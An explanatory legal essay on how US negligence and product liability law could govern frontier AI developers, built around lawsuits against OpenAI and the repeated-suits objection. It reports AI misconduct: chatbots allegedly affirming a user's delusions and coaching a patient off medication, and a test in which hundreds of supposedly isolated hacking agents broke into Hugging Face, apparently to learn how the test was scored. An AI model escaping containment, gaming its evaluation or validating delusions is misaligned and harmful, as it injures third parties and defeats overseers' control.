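# Negligence and Product Liability Law as Rules for Frontier AI Developers, and the Objection from Repeated Suits

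## How injury lawsuits work in the United States

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. American courts have long applied tort law to car crashes, surgical errors and faulty machines. Since 2024, families of people who died after long exchanges with chatbots have sued AI companies, mainly for negligence and product liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability makes those who sell or distribute a product liable for harm caused by a defect in it. Some scholars hold that such suits can govern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, by making carelessness expensive. Critics reply that repeated suits over the same conduct could lead a developer to withdraw useful products.

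A suit filed in San Francisco on 11 December 2025 illustrates the rules. Suzanne Adams, aged 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. Police said that he killed her in early August 2025 and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, along with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its business partner Microsoft. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports the estate's claim that, over months of conversation, ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's beliefs that his mother was watching him through a printer and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The estate also claims that OpenAI loosened the model's safeguards and squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google to market by a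 day. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true. OpenAI's spokesperson called the deaths heartbreaking and said the company would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

Adams never used ChatGPT, according to her estate, so she had no contract with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reported that her lawyers describe the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

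### What a plaintiff must prove in negligence

The estate has to prove duty, breach, injury and causation, each on the balance of the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists these four elements.

A plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care, which varies with the relationship between them. A motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the stricter standard of the profession. The estate must persuade a judge that OpenAI owed some care to people who live with its users. It must then show breach, a failure to take the care owed, and will point to the shortened testing. Courts judge breach by looking at expert opinion and industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

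A death clearly counts as an injury, but other losses may not. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic harm, such as revenue a business loses without damage to anyone's person or property.

Causation is the hardest of the four elements to prove in this case. The estate must show that Soelberg would not have killed his mother without OpenAI's breach, although the estate itself says he was already mentally unstable when he encountered the model. It must also show that the link was direct enough to justify liability, which usually means that OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated this sort of harm. This is harder to show when someone else committed a crime. Courts tend to treat a third party's misuse of a product as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a "somewhat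 nebulous and pliable concept". OpenAI is already disputing causation in other cases. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, partly on the ground that the company is not responsible for a criminal's use of factual information.

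### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour and left them badly secured. The barges drifted off, and one of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away. She sank with her cargo of flour. The barge's owner wanted full compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had also been careless.

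Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The test would reduce the expected loss by $5 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the test cost $8 million, the developer could skip it without being negligent, and the victims of an accident would bear the loss themselves. The relevant P is the reduction in probability that the precaution would bring. A developer is therefore not negligent for failing to test when no affordable test would reduce the risk, even if the risk is large, though it may be negligent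 for releasing the product at all.

Economists like the formula because, under certain general conditions, it leads both injurers and victims to take the efficient amount of care. In the example, a developer that skips the $2 million test faces $10 million in expected damages (2 per cent of $500 million), while one that runs it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so the developer runs the test. This depends on a court that can estimate the figures well enough, and Hand himself put no number on any of his three variables. His ruling was also narrow. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, unless there was an excuse for the absence, and he left the question of nights open. The owner recovered full damages for the collision but only two thirds for the sinking.

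### Defects and strict liability

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they caused, however careful they were. American judges extended it to products in the mid-twentieth century. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay critical of the change, credits the idea to a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi, who wanted liability to push manufacturers to compete on safety. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* reports that by the mid-1970s most states had adopted provisions identical or similar to those in the Restatement. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, writes the Restatement, a summary of the law, to guide courts.

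Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove, among other things, that the product was defective when a commercial seller sold it and that the defect caused an injury, according to the Congressional Research Service. The plaintiff need not prove carelessness. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person its product injures. Hyperdimensional describes the manufacturer as being to blame once a consumer proved that the product had caused the harm, which omits the requirement to prove a defect.

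Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a particular unit, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack in the glass. Liability for this kind of defect is strict in the full sense, so even the best quality control in the industry is no defence. A design defect is a danger built into every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they could have avoided had they known. The Adams estate pleads a design defect and a failure to warn, alongside negligence and wrongful death, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The warning claim fits awkwardly because Adams never opened the product, so a notice on the screen could have protected her only by changing what her son did.

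Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer, reasonable alternative. Courts in California, where the bank sued, use both, but they apply the consumer-expectation test only to products about which ordinary users can form sensible expectations. A jury might well have such expectations of a ladder, but it is less clear what anyone expects of a chatbot that is talking to a man with delusions.

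Under the Third Restatement of 1998, courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its utility. Hyperdimensional, in a later correction to the essay, accepts that this made liability for design "more like negligence rather than strict liability". The test closely resembles Hand's formula. The extra cost of an alternative design, including any lost usefulness, takes the place of B, and the harm the alternative would have prevented takes the place of P × L. The plaintiff ordinarily has to show that such an alternative was available. The main difference from negligence is that jurors examine the product rather than the company's conduct. The Restatement does not bind any court, and van der Merwe and colleagues stress that the strictness of product liability varies considerably from state to state. California is harder on manufacturers. Since its Supreme Court decided *Barker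 v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who relies on risk and utility need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a jury heard the Adams case under that rule, OpenAI would have to justify a chatbot that went along with delusional premises, perhaps by showing that one built to challenge them would have been much less useful to everyone else.

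Because the theories overlap, plaintiffs plead them together. Edelson PC, which also represents the Adams estate, filed five counts in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), including strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, and negligent failure to warn. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, as OpenAI argues in the Florida cases, the negligence counts can survive.

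### Who decides and who pays

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case before legislatures began to amend it. A company that sells across the country is therefore subject to fifty related but different sets of rules. States disagree, for example, about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreements over the misuse of AI. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that these differences burden small developers most, because they cannot afford large compliance teams. Congress could displace state tort law by statute, within constitutional limits.

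The deaths in Greenwich have produced two suits in two court systems. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court about three weeks after the bank sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the second case as a duplicate, but he refused on 13 April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported. He reasoned that whether the model's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. How far a finding in one case binds the parties in the next depends on issue preclusion, the rule that a party who lost on a question may not argue it again. In state court, the judge in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) ordered twelve suits against OpenAI from four counties to be coordinated, which OpenAI supported and the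 bank opposed.

In most tort cases that reach trial, a jury decides whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product, and how much the defendant owes. The judge can dismiss a weak claim before trial and reduce an excessive award afterwards. Hyperdimensional gives the example of Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a hose accident soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, and several rounds of appeal reduced the award to $21 million.

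The vast majority of viable injury claims settle, and the rest can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Settlements produce no ruling, so a new industry may wait a long time for courts to establish what reasonable care means for it.

The way each side pays its lawyers affects which claims people bring and which ones settle. Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins, while in England the loser pays most of the winner's costs. Injured people in the United States can rarely afford to pay a lawyer themselves, so their lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers, often around a third, and nothing if the client loses. This lets a family without savings sue a very rich company. It also leads lawyers to turn down claims that would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. A lawyer working for a third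 of the proceeds won't spend $200,000 on expert witnesses for a claim worth $30,000. Defendants pay their lawyers even when they win. If a trial would cost a developer $3 million, it may sensibly pay $1 million to settle a suit it expects to win, unless it fears that the payment will attract more claims.

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss. They cover medical bills, lost earnings, and harms that are harder to price, such as pain and suffering. For especially egregious conduct, a jury may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages must be "both reasonable and proportionate" to the harm, as Justia notes, and some states cap them by statute. First County Bank is asking for punitive damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in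 ChatGPT.

### What the suits are meant to achieve

Legal writers usually give tort law three functions: to compensate the injured, to deter dangerous conduct, and to redress wrongs, whether by holding the wrongdoer to account or by punishing them. A lawsuit can serve some of these functions without serving the others. Suzanne Adams has died, so only her estate can be compensated. A verdict in the estate's favour might matter to her family as redress even if OpenAI had already fixed the problem and did not need to be deterred.

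The dispute over frontier AI is mostly about deterrence. A company deciding whether to delay a release for more testing can compare the cost of the delay with its expected liability, which is the probability of paying times the amount. If expected liability is close to the harm that the company's carelessness would do, the company has reason to take the right amount of care before anyone is hurt. If it is much lower, the company will cut corners, and if it is much higher, the company may hold back products that would do more good than harm. Hyperdimensional contends that American liability law has already driven vaccine makers out of the market and diving boards out of public pools in this way. van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful about tort law, but they too give it only a secondary role and would choose regulation if they had to pick one.

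Can such lawsuits, which come after the harm and mostly end in private settlements, govern how companies develop frontier AI? If they can, would the prospect of repeated suits over the same conduct, before different juries, defeat that purpose?

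## What negligence and product liability require of frontier AI developers

Lawsuits can change how a company develops AI only if the law covers the decisions that create the danger. A developer makes many of these decisions before any customer sees the model, including how well to guard it against theft, who can try it, and what work to give it inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only part of current tort law that covers all three.

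Most scholars of AI liability have wanted to replace negligence with something stricter. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, disagrees, but he does not think negligence is enough as it stands. He wants judges to extend it in two ways and the government to regulate frontier developers before harm occurs.

### Harm without a sale

Product liability applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, while the general duty of care in negligence has no such limit. The difference matters most for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

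If an employee steals the weights of a badly guarded model and uses it to kill many people, product liability does not apply because the developer has sold nothing, but a negligence claim could succeed even though somebody else did the killing. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Courts sometimes refuse on policy grounds to impose such a duty when the harm comes from another person's crime, but they are more willing to impose it when someone has stolen a dangerous thing and the harm was severe and easy to foresee. Ramakrishnan extends this reasoning to model weights, which is a small extension. In Hand's formula, the harm a thief could do would count towards L, so a developer would have to spend more on guarding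 a more dangerous model.

The same reasoning covers a developer that hands its weights to someone else. OpenAI representatives, with an armed escort, carried the weights of the company's o3 model in locked briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. If a developer transferred its weights less carefully and a foreign government intercepted them, the victims could sue in negligence but not in product liability. The same would be true if a developer judged a model too dangerous to release, lent it to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff, and one of those staff misused it.

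It is less clear whether product liability applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It may apply to a company that does this for commercial advantage, since the Restatement covers firms that give products away to promote their business. It almost certainly does not apply to a developer with no commercial motive. Courts could broaden the idea of a sale to cover such developers, but a hobbyist who built a free app on the downloaded model might then owe damages for the original developer's mistake, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects.

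Developers also use their best models internally. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that never releases a model but uses it to sell the company's other products on message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until he attacks the brother. The brother could sue only in negligence, because the company never sold or distributed the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

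In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Because OpenAI was running the agents itself, Hugging Face could hardly bring a product liability claim. A negligence claim would look more promising, at least at first.

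Hugging Face could argue that anyone who tests hacking agents should foresee that they may hack something outside the test. It would not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the details. Choi, a law professor who writes on software, points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the exact manner of an injury is unimportant if its general nature was foreseeable. He is also unconvinced by the argument that the AI broke the chain of causation by acting on its own. In his view, a developer that sends out a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for it.

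California has enacted a similar rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available. If California law governed the case, OpenAI could still argue that it had taken reasonable steps to contain the agents, or that Hugging Face had protected its own systems poorly.

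The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. If Hugging Face lost mainly staff time and the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, a court might treat the loss as purely economic, which the general duty of care does not cover. Choi notes that data-breach cases have become a notable exception, but the plaintiffs in those cases are usually people whose data a company failed to protect, and Hugging Face was not in that position. Negligence law, as courts now apply it, may therefore give poor coverage to the clearest real example of harm without a sale.

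### Two gaps in negligence

Ramakrishnan calls this difficulty the "remedial black-hole problem". In his example, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. The customer could sue a human salesman for fraud, and usually his employer too. But the software is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud, and the developer did not intend any. A negligence claim fails as well, because the customer's loss is purely economic. A child likewise has no claim if a chatbot's sexualised conversation causes severe distress but no physical injury. Courts have kept these limits on negligence claims because economic and emotional losses spread widely and are hard to measure, so a general duty could expose defendants to almost unlimited claims.

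Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. The developer would be liable only if it had been careless. The law of fraud, assault or harassment would determine only which economic and emotional harms count, which would keep the new duty from growing without limit. Some other scholars would instead treat the model like an employee and hold the developer liable for the model's wrongs.

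Breaking into a computer system is a federal crime when a person does it, so under this rule OpenAI would owe Hugging Face a duty of care even for financial loss. A judge would have to accept that the duty covers agents a company runs itself as well as those it releases, as Ramakrishnan's wider argument implies. Two senators have proposed a statutory version of the duty that covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable if they knew or had reason to know what their agents could do and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. It would go further than Ramakrishnan's duty by exposing developers to criminal charges as well as damages.

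Proving a breach is a separate difficulty. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the parents must still prove what the company did wrong, which usually takes internal documents and expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan expects that most such parents would eventually succeed, because a company whose model behaves so badly has probably been careless. But he worries that the expense lowers the settlement they can get or stops them from suing at all.

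His remedy adapts an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, without evidence of who it was or what they did wrong. Ramakrishnan would likewise let a plaintiff take her case to the jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned. She would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury, and jurors could still find for the developer. He also considers a stronger version, under which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

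He suggests several possible definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear public expectations of safety, or behaviour that contradicts the developer's own specific intentions for the model. He would also accept leaving the term open at first, as judges once did with "defect".

A loose definition would be risky, because a bad output from a chatbot is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If one in a million received dangerous advice, there would be more than 300 cases a week, some of which a careful developer might have been unable to prevent. The inference of carelessness is strong when ordinary testing would have caught the behaviour and weak when it was a rare fluke. Ramakrishnan means his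 rule for clear and egregious failures, but judges would have to limit it to those.

Making it easier for plaintiffs to reach a jury could also reduce what the public learns. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have to investigate a company's safety decisions, and some research suggests that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it pays. Ramakrishnan accepts the point but would not make an injured person bear extra costs to inform the public. He adds that plaintiffs have plenty of reason to look for evidence of carelessness anyway, and that the early suits against OpenAI already contain detailed allegations about hurried testing.

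### The case for product liability

Product liability gives plaintiffs another way to address the problem of proof. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recommends it because it focuses on defects in the AI system rather than on the "often-opaque practices of AI developers". The injured person can compare the system with a safer design, a test courts have refined over several decades, instead of reconstructing who at the company knew what.

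The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, are suing OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that they allege ChatGPT drew up a plan that took her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days. Their complaint, filed in San Francisco, argues that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." It compares two provisions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority.

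In product liability terms, the parents point to an alternative design that OpenAI already used for another purpose. That makes it hard for the company to argue that the safer design was impossible. It could still argue that the design would be worse, because a chatbot that refused every question about prescriptions would be useless to many patients with sensible questions. The jury would have to weigh that loss. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan used a model it has since discontinued. No court has tested the family's claims.

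Sharkey sees two further advantages. A seller who learns after the sale that its product poses a substantial risk may have to warn people about it, so a developer would have to keep checking a model for risks after launch. Makers of components can also be liable, which matters because many firms build their services on a frontier developer's model. Sharkey also suggests that a developer might be liable for dangers that others add, such as when other people retrain an image generator on child abuse images. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a maker of bare-metal equipment could have to warn about asbestos parts that another company supplied. The analogy is imperfect, since *DeVries* was a maritime case and the duty arose because the equipment needed the added part to work. An image generator works without being retrained on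 illegal material.

Sharkey does not think that lawsuits are enough on their own. Her model is the regulation of medicines, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale and lawsuits reveal risks that appear afterwards. Ramakrishnan reports that *Untangling AI Liability*, her forthcoming article with Kenneth Abraham, assigns some harms to product liability, some to strict liability and some to negligence, and would leave others without liability.

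Apart from the need for a sale, Ramakrishnan's main worry about product liability is that it would direct jurors to the finished product and the interests of its consumers. But developers exercise much of their care through procedures, such as releasing a model in stages, and the people at risk include many who never use the model, such as Suzanne Adams.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

None of this helps a plaintiff if the court decides that a chatbot is a service. Courts have traditionally not applied strict liability to services, such as medical or legal advice, or to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher because the alleged defect was in the book's ideas, not the physical book. The court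 distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom, and it is hard to say whether its answer was more like an aeronautical chart or the encyclopedia.

Sharkey would treat something as a product if a company mass-produces it and could therefore cause widespread harm, whether or not it is tangible. ChatGPT would be a product under this test because the same system serves everyone. An AI agent specially trained to imitate one law firm's work might be a service.

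The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the service was a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than about ideas or expressions within it. This distinction is easy to apply to a complaint that the app failed to check users' ages, but harder to apply to a complaint that the chatbot said something terrible, because a flaw in the model's design appears only in what the model says.

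*Garcia* has limited force as a precedent. The judge ruled at an early stage, on state law, and other courts are free to disagree. The parties were reported in January 2026 to have settled, so no appeal court reviewed the point. Earlier cases about apps and social media are split. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about particular features of social media platforms. Also in 2023, a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products, partly because each user experiences them differently, but allowed the negligence claims to proceed. The coordinated ChatGPT cases, including the Adams suit, are in California state courts, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind the judge who hears them.

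OpenAI is contesting the point in the Florida State University cases. The families and survivors have amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court on product liability principles. Congress does not appear to have acted on it as of December 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported in October that a House Democrat had circulated a newer draft proposal that would also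 make it easier to sue AI developers.

Legislation could also narrow the states' role. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described talks in September 2026 on a federal "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The proposal would also block states from enforcing some of their own laws on those risks. Depending on how it is worded, victims of a catastrophe might lose the state negligence claims Ramakrishnan relies on.

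### What reasonable care means in AI development

A negligence suit requires a standard for judging the developer, and Choi doubts that software has one. He writes that after decades of attempts to define reasonable software development, programmers remain sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. The early standards for AI are no firmer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists values such as safety, fairness and privacy in its AI Risk Management Framework but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". That gives jurors little guidance, so if experts disagree on whether a model needs two weeks of testing or ten, the verdict may depend on which expert the jurors prefer.

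Choi suggests holding AI developers to the customs of their profession, as courts do with doctors and lawyers. Where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows any established one has taken due care. Developers could therefore try different methods, but courts could still find them negligent for practices that all developers would reject. Experts would have to describe the industry's customs in open court. The rule's weakness is that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Choi sees the field's small size and similar methods as reasons to hope for agreement on standards, but the same conditions could lead a few competitors to settle on a low standard.

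Ordinary negligence law guards against this, because a company cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless. Hand, the judge in the barge case, made this point earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their tows in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had working radios. Hand held the tugs unseaworthy even though few tug owners then supplied radios.

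Supporters of negligence can also reply that AI developers are writing the standard themselves. The largest companies publish frameworks describing the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply, and statutes in California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose such protocols. If a company skips a test it promised to run, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask why. Choi accepts that government standards could serve too, if agencies made them precise enough. Breaking a standard with the force of law could prove carelessness, and following one would be good evidence of care.

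The suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, show the limits of this approach. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but did not tell the police. The company said the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling them, an "imminent and credible" risk. If that is right, OpenAI followed its reporting rule, and the plaintiffs must persuade a jury that the rule was unreasonable.

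They need a standard from outside the company for that, and the available ones come from other fields. Since 1976, California courts have required psychotherapists to take steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the federal court in California not to apply the therapists' standard to it. The comparison is arguable either way. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat. OpenAI has far more users than any clinic has patients, but it can search their conversations automatically. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep most of the conversations secret, so the public will be able to see at least part of the information the company had.

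If a company's own rules can be used against it at trial, its lawyers may push for vaguer commitments. The disclosure statutes limit this by requiring developers to publish something, but they leave most of the content to the developer. Negligence law should therefore work best against crude failures, such as ignoring a known danger or skipping a promised test. It will be less predictable on finer questions, such as how long to test or how many harmless requests a model should refuse to block a harmful one.

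### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm that especially dangerous AI systems cause, which would avoid the argument over reasonable care. He is concerned about dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, where a developer can take reasonable care, cause a disaster and owe nothing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, his paper due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, also proposes wider use of punitive damages.

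Suppose a developer has taken every known precaution, but releasing its model still carries a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, an expected loss of $100 million. The developer expects to make $60 million from the release. If the court looks only at the developer's precautions, the developer will owe nothing and will release the model. Under strict liability it expects to pay $100 million, so it waits. A court could in theory reach the same result by calling the release itself negligent, but courts rarely judge whether a company should have carried on an activity. This calculation leaves out benefits to the public that the developer cannot charge for. Those benefits are Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence, and Weil would reward them with subsidies.

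Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would extend this rule to AI development. They have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. The Third Restatement also excludes any activity in common usage, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common.

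A legislature could override these limits, but it would have to say which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. These models differ in how much risk they create, which negligence already takes into account. This criticism is fair against a vague statute, but weaker against one that named a few capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and left everything else to negligence.

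Strict liability works well when the defendant knows better than anyone how to prevent the harm, because it gives the defendant a financial reason to use that knowledge. Choi objects that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them for releasing the model. Weil's argument depends on that penalty being useful, since it gives a developer a reason to wait until it knows more. Choi concedes that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

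Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of it for egregious behaviour, such as encouraging a user's plainly psychotic delusions. In those cases he and Weil would mostly hold the same companies liable, because the behaviour is already strong evidence of carelessness. They disagree about whether a developer should be liable when it took reasonable care and its model still caused a disaster.

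## The repeated-suits objection and its premises

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which cases a developer should lose. The repeated-suits objection is about the number of cases, and it would apply even if the law in each one were sensible. Its holders argue that tort law cannot govern AI development because people can sue a developer over the same conduct without limit. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

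1. A model with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in many harms, and each harm is a possible claim.
2. A different jury judges each claim afresh, under a vague standard and often under the law of a different state.
3. Defence costs, settlements and verdicts add up, with no ceiling tied to the harm.
4. Developers respond by withholding useful systems.
5. Tort law therefore cannot govern frontier AI development well.

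Critics seldom set it out this way, and some who accept the early premises reject the conclusion.

### Why critics expect so many suits

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, explains in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (February 2025) that software companies have faced few injury suits because tort suits mostly concern physical harm, lawyers have struggled to say what careful programming is, and users accept contracts in which the company disclaims liability. Makers of physical goods once relied on such contracts too, until judges stopped enforcing them. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), Traynor held a car dealer strictly liable even though its contract with the buyer limited what it owed. Ball fears that judges will treat AI companies the same way, without any legislature voting for it, and that suits "will proliferate" once they do.

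His evidence that this has begun is mixed. He writes that Snap was liable for a filter that displayed users' speed and led to car crashes. But in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court decided only that the statute protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not bar the suit. The chatbot cases are better evidence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI as the start of large-scale products litigation, though twelve is very few for a service with so many users.

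Ball also thinks the law leads people to sue the wrong defendants. A driver who causes a crash may have no insurance or savings, so the victim has a reason to look for a flaw in the car and sue its maker. When a reader objected that the victim must still prove that the design contributed to the crash, Ball replied that this is "extremely nebulous and hard to adjudicate" and that there are hundreds of thousands of such cases, if not millions, but he gave no source for the number. The incentive he describes is real, however, and it applies to AI developers. For example, the victims of the Florida State University shooting could collect far more from OpenAI than from the gunman.

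Early victories can also encourage weaker claims. In *Large Libel Models* (2023), law professor Eugene Volokh examines chatbots that make up damaging statements about real people. He thinks the law already supports some claims over such statements. The strongest involve invented quotations, especially if the company has been told about them and the chatbot keeps repeating them. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, an excerpt on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he predicts that allowing these claims would bring many more, "sound or not", and that judges might stretch reasonable precedents into unreasonable rules.

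### A new jury each time

Some of the best support for premise 2 comes from Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, and two coauthors, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024; key findings reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability*, 2024), they explain that verdicts are hard to predict, particularly for a new technology, because lay juries apply broad standards such as reasonable care to very specific facts. Which state's law governs a case depends partly on where the harm happened. They accept that a developer whose model did damage in many states could face many costly suits, each potentially under different rules.

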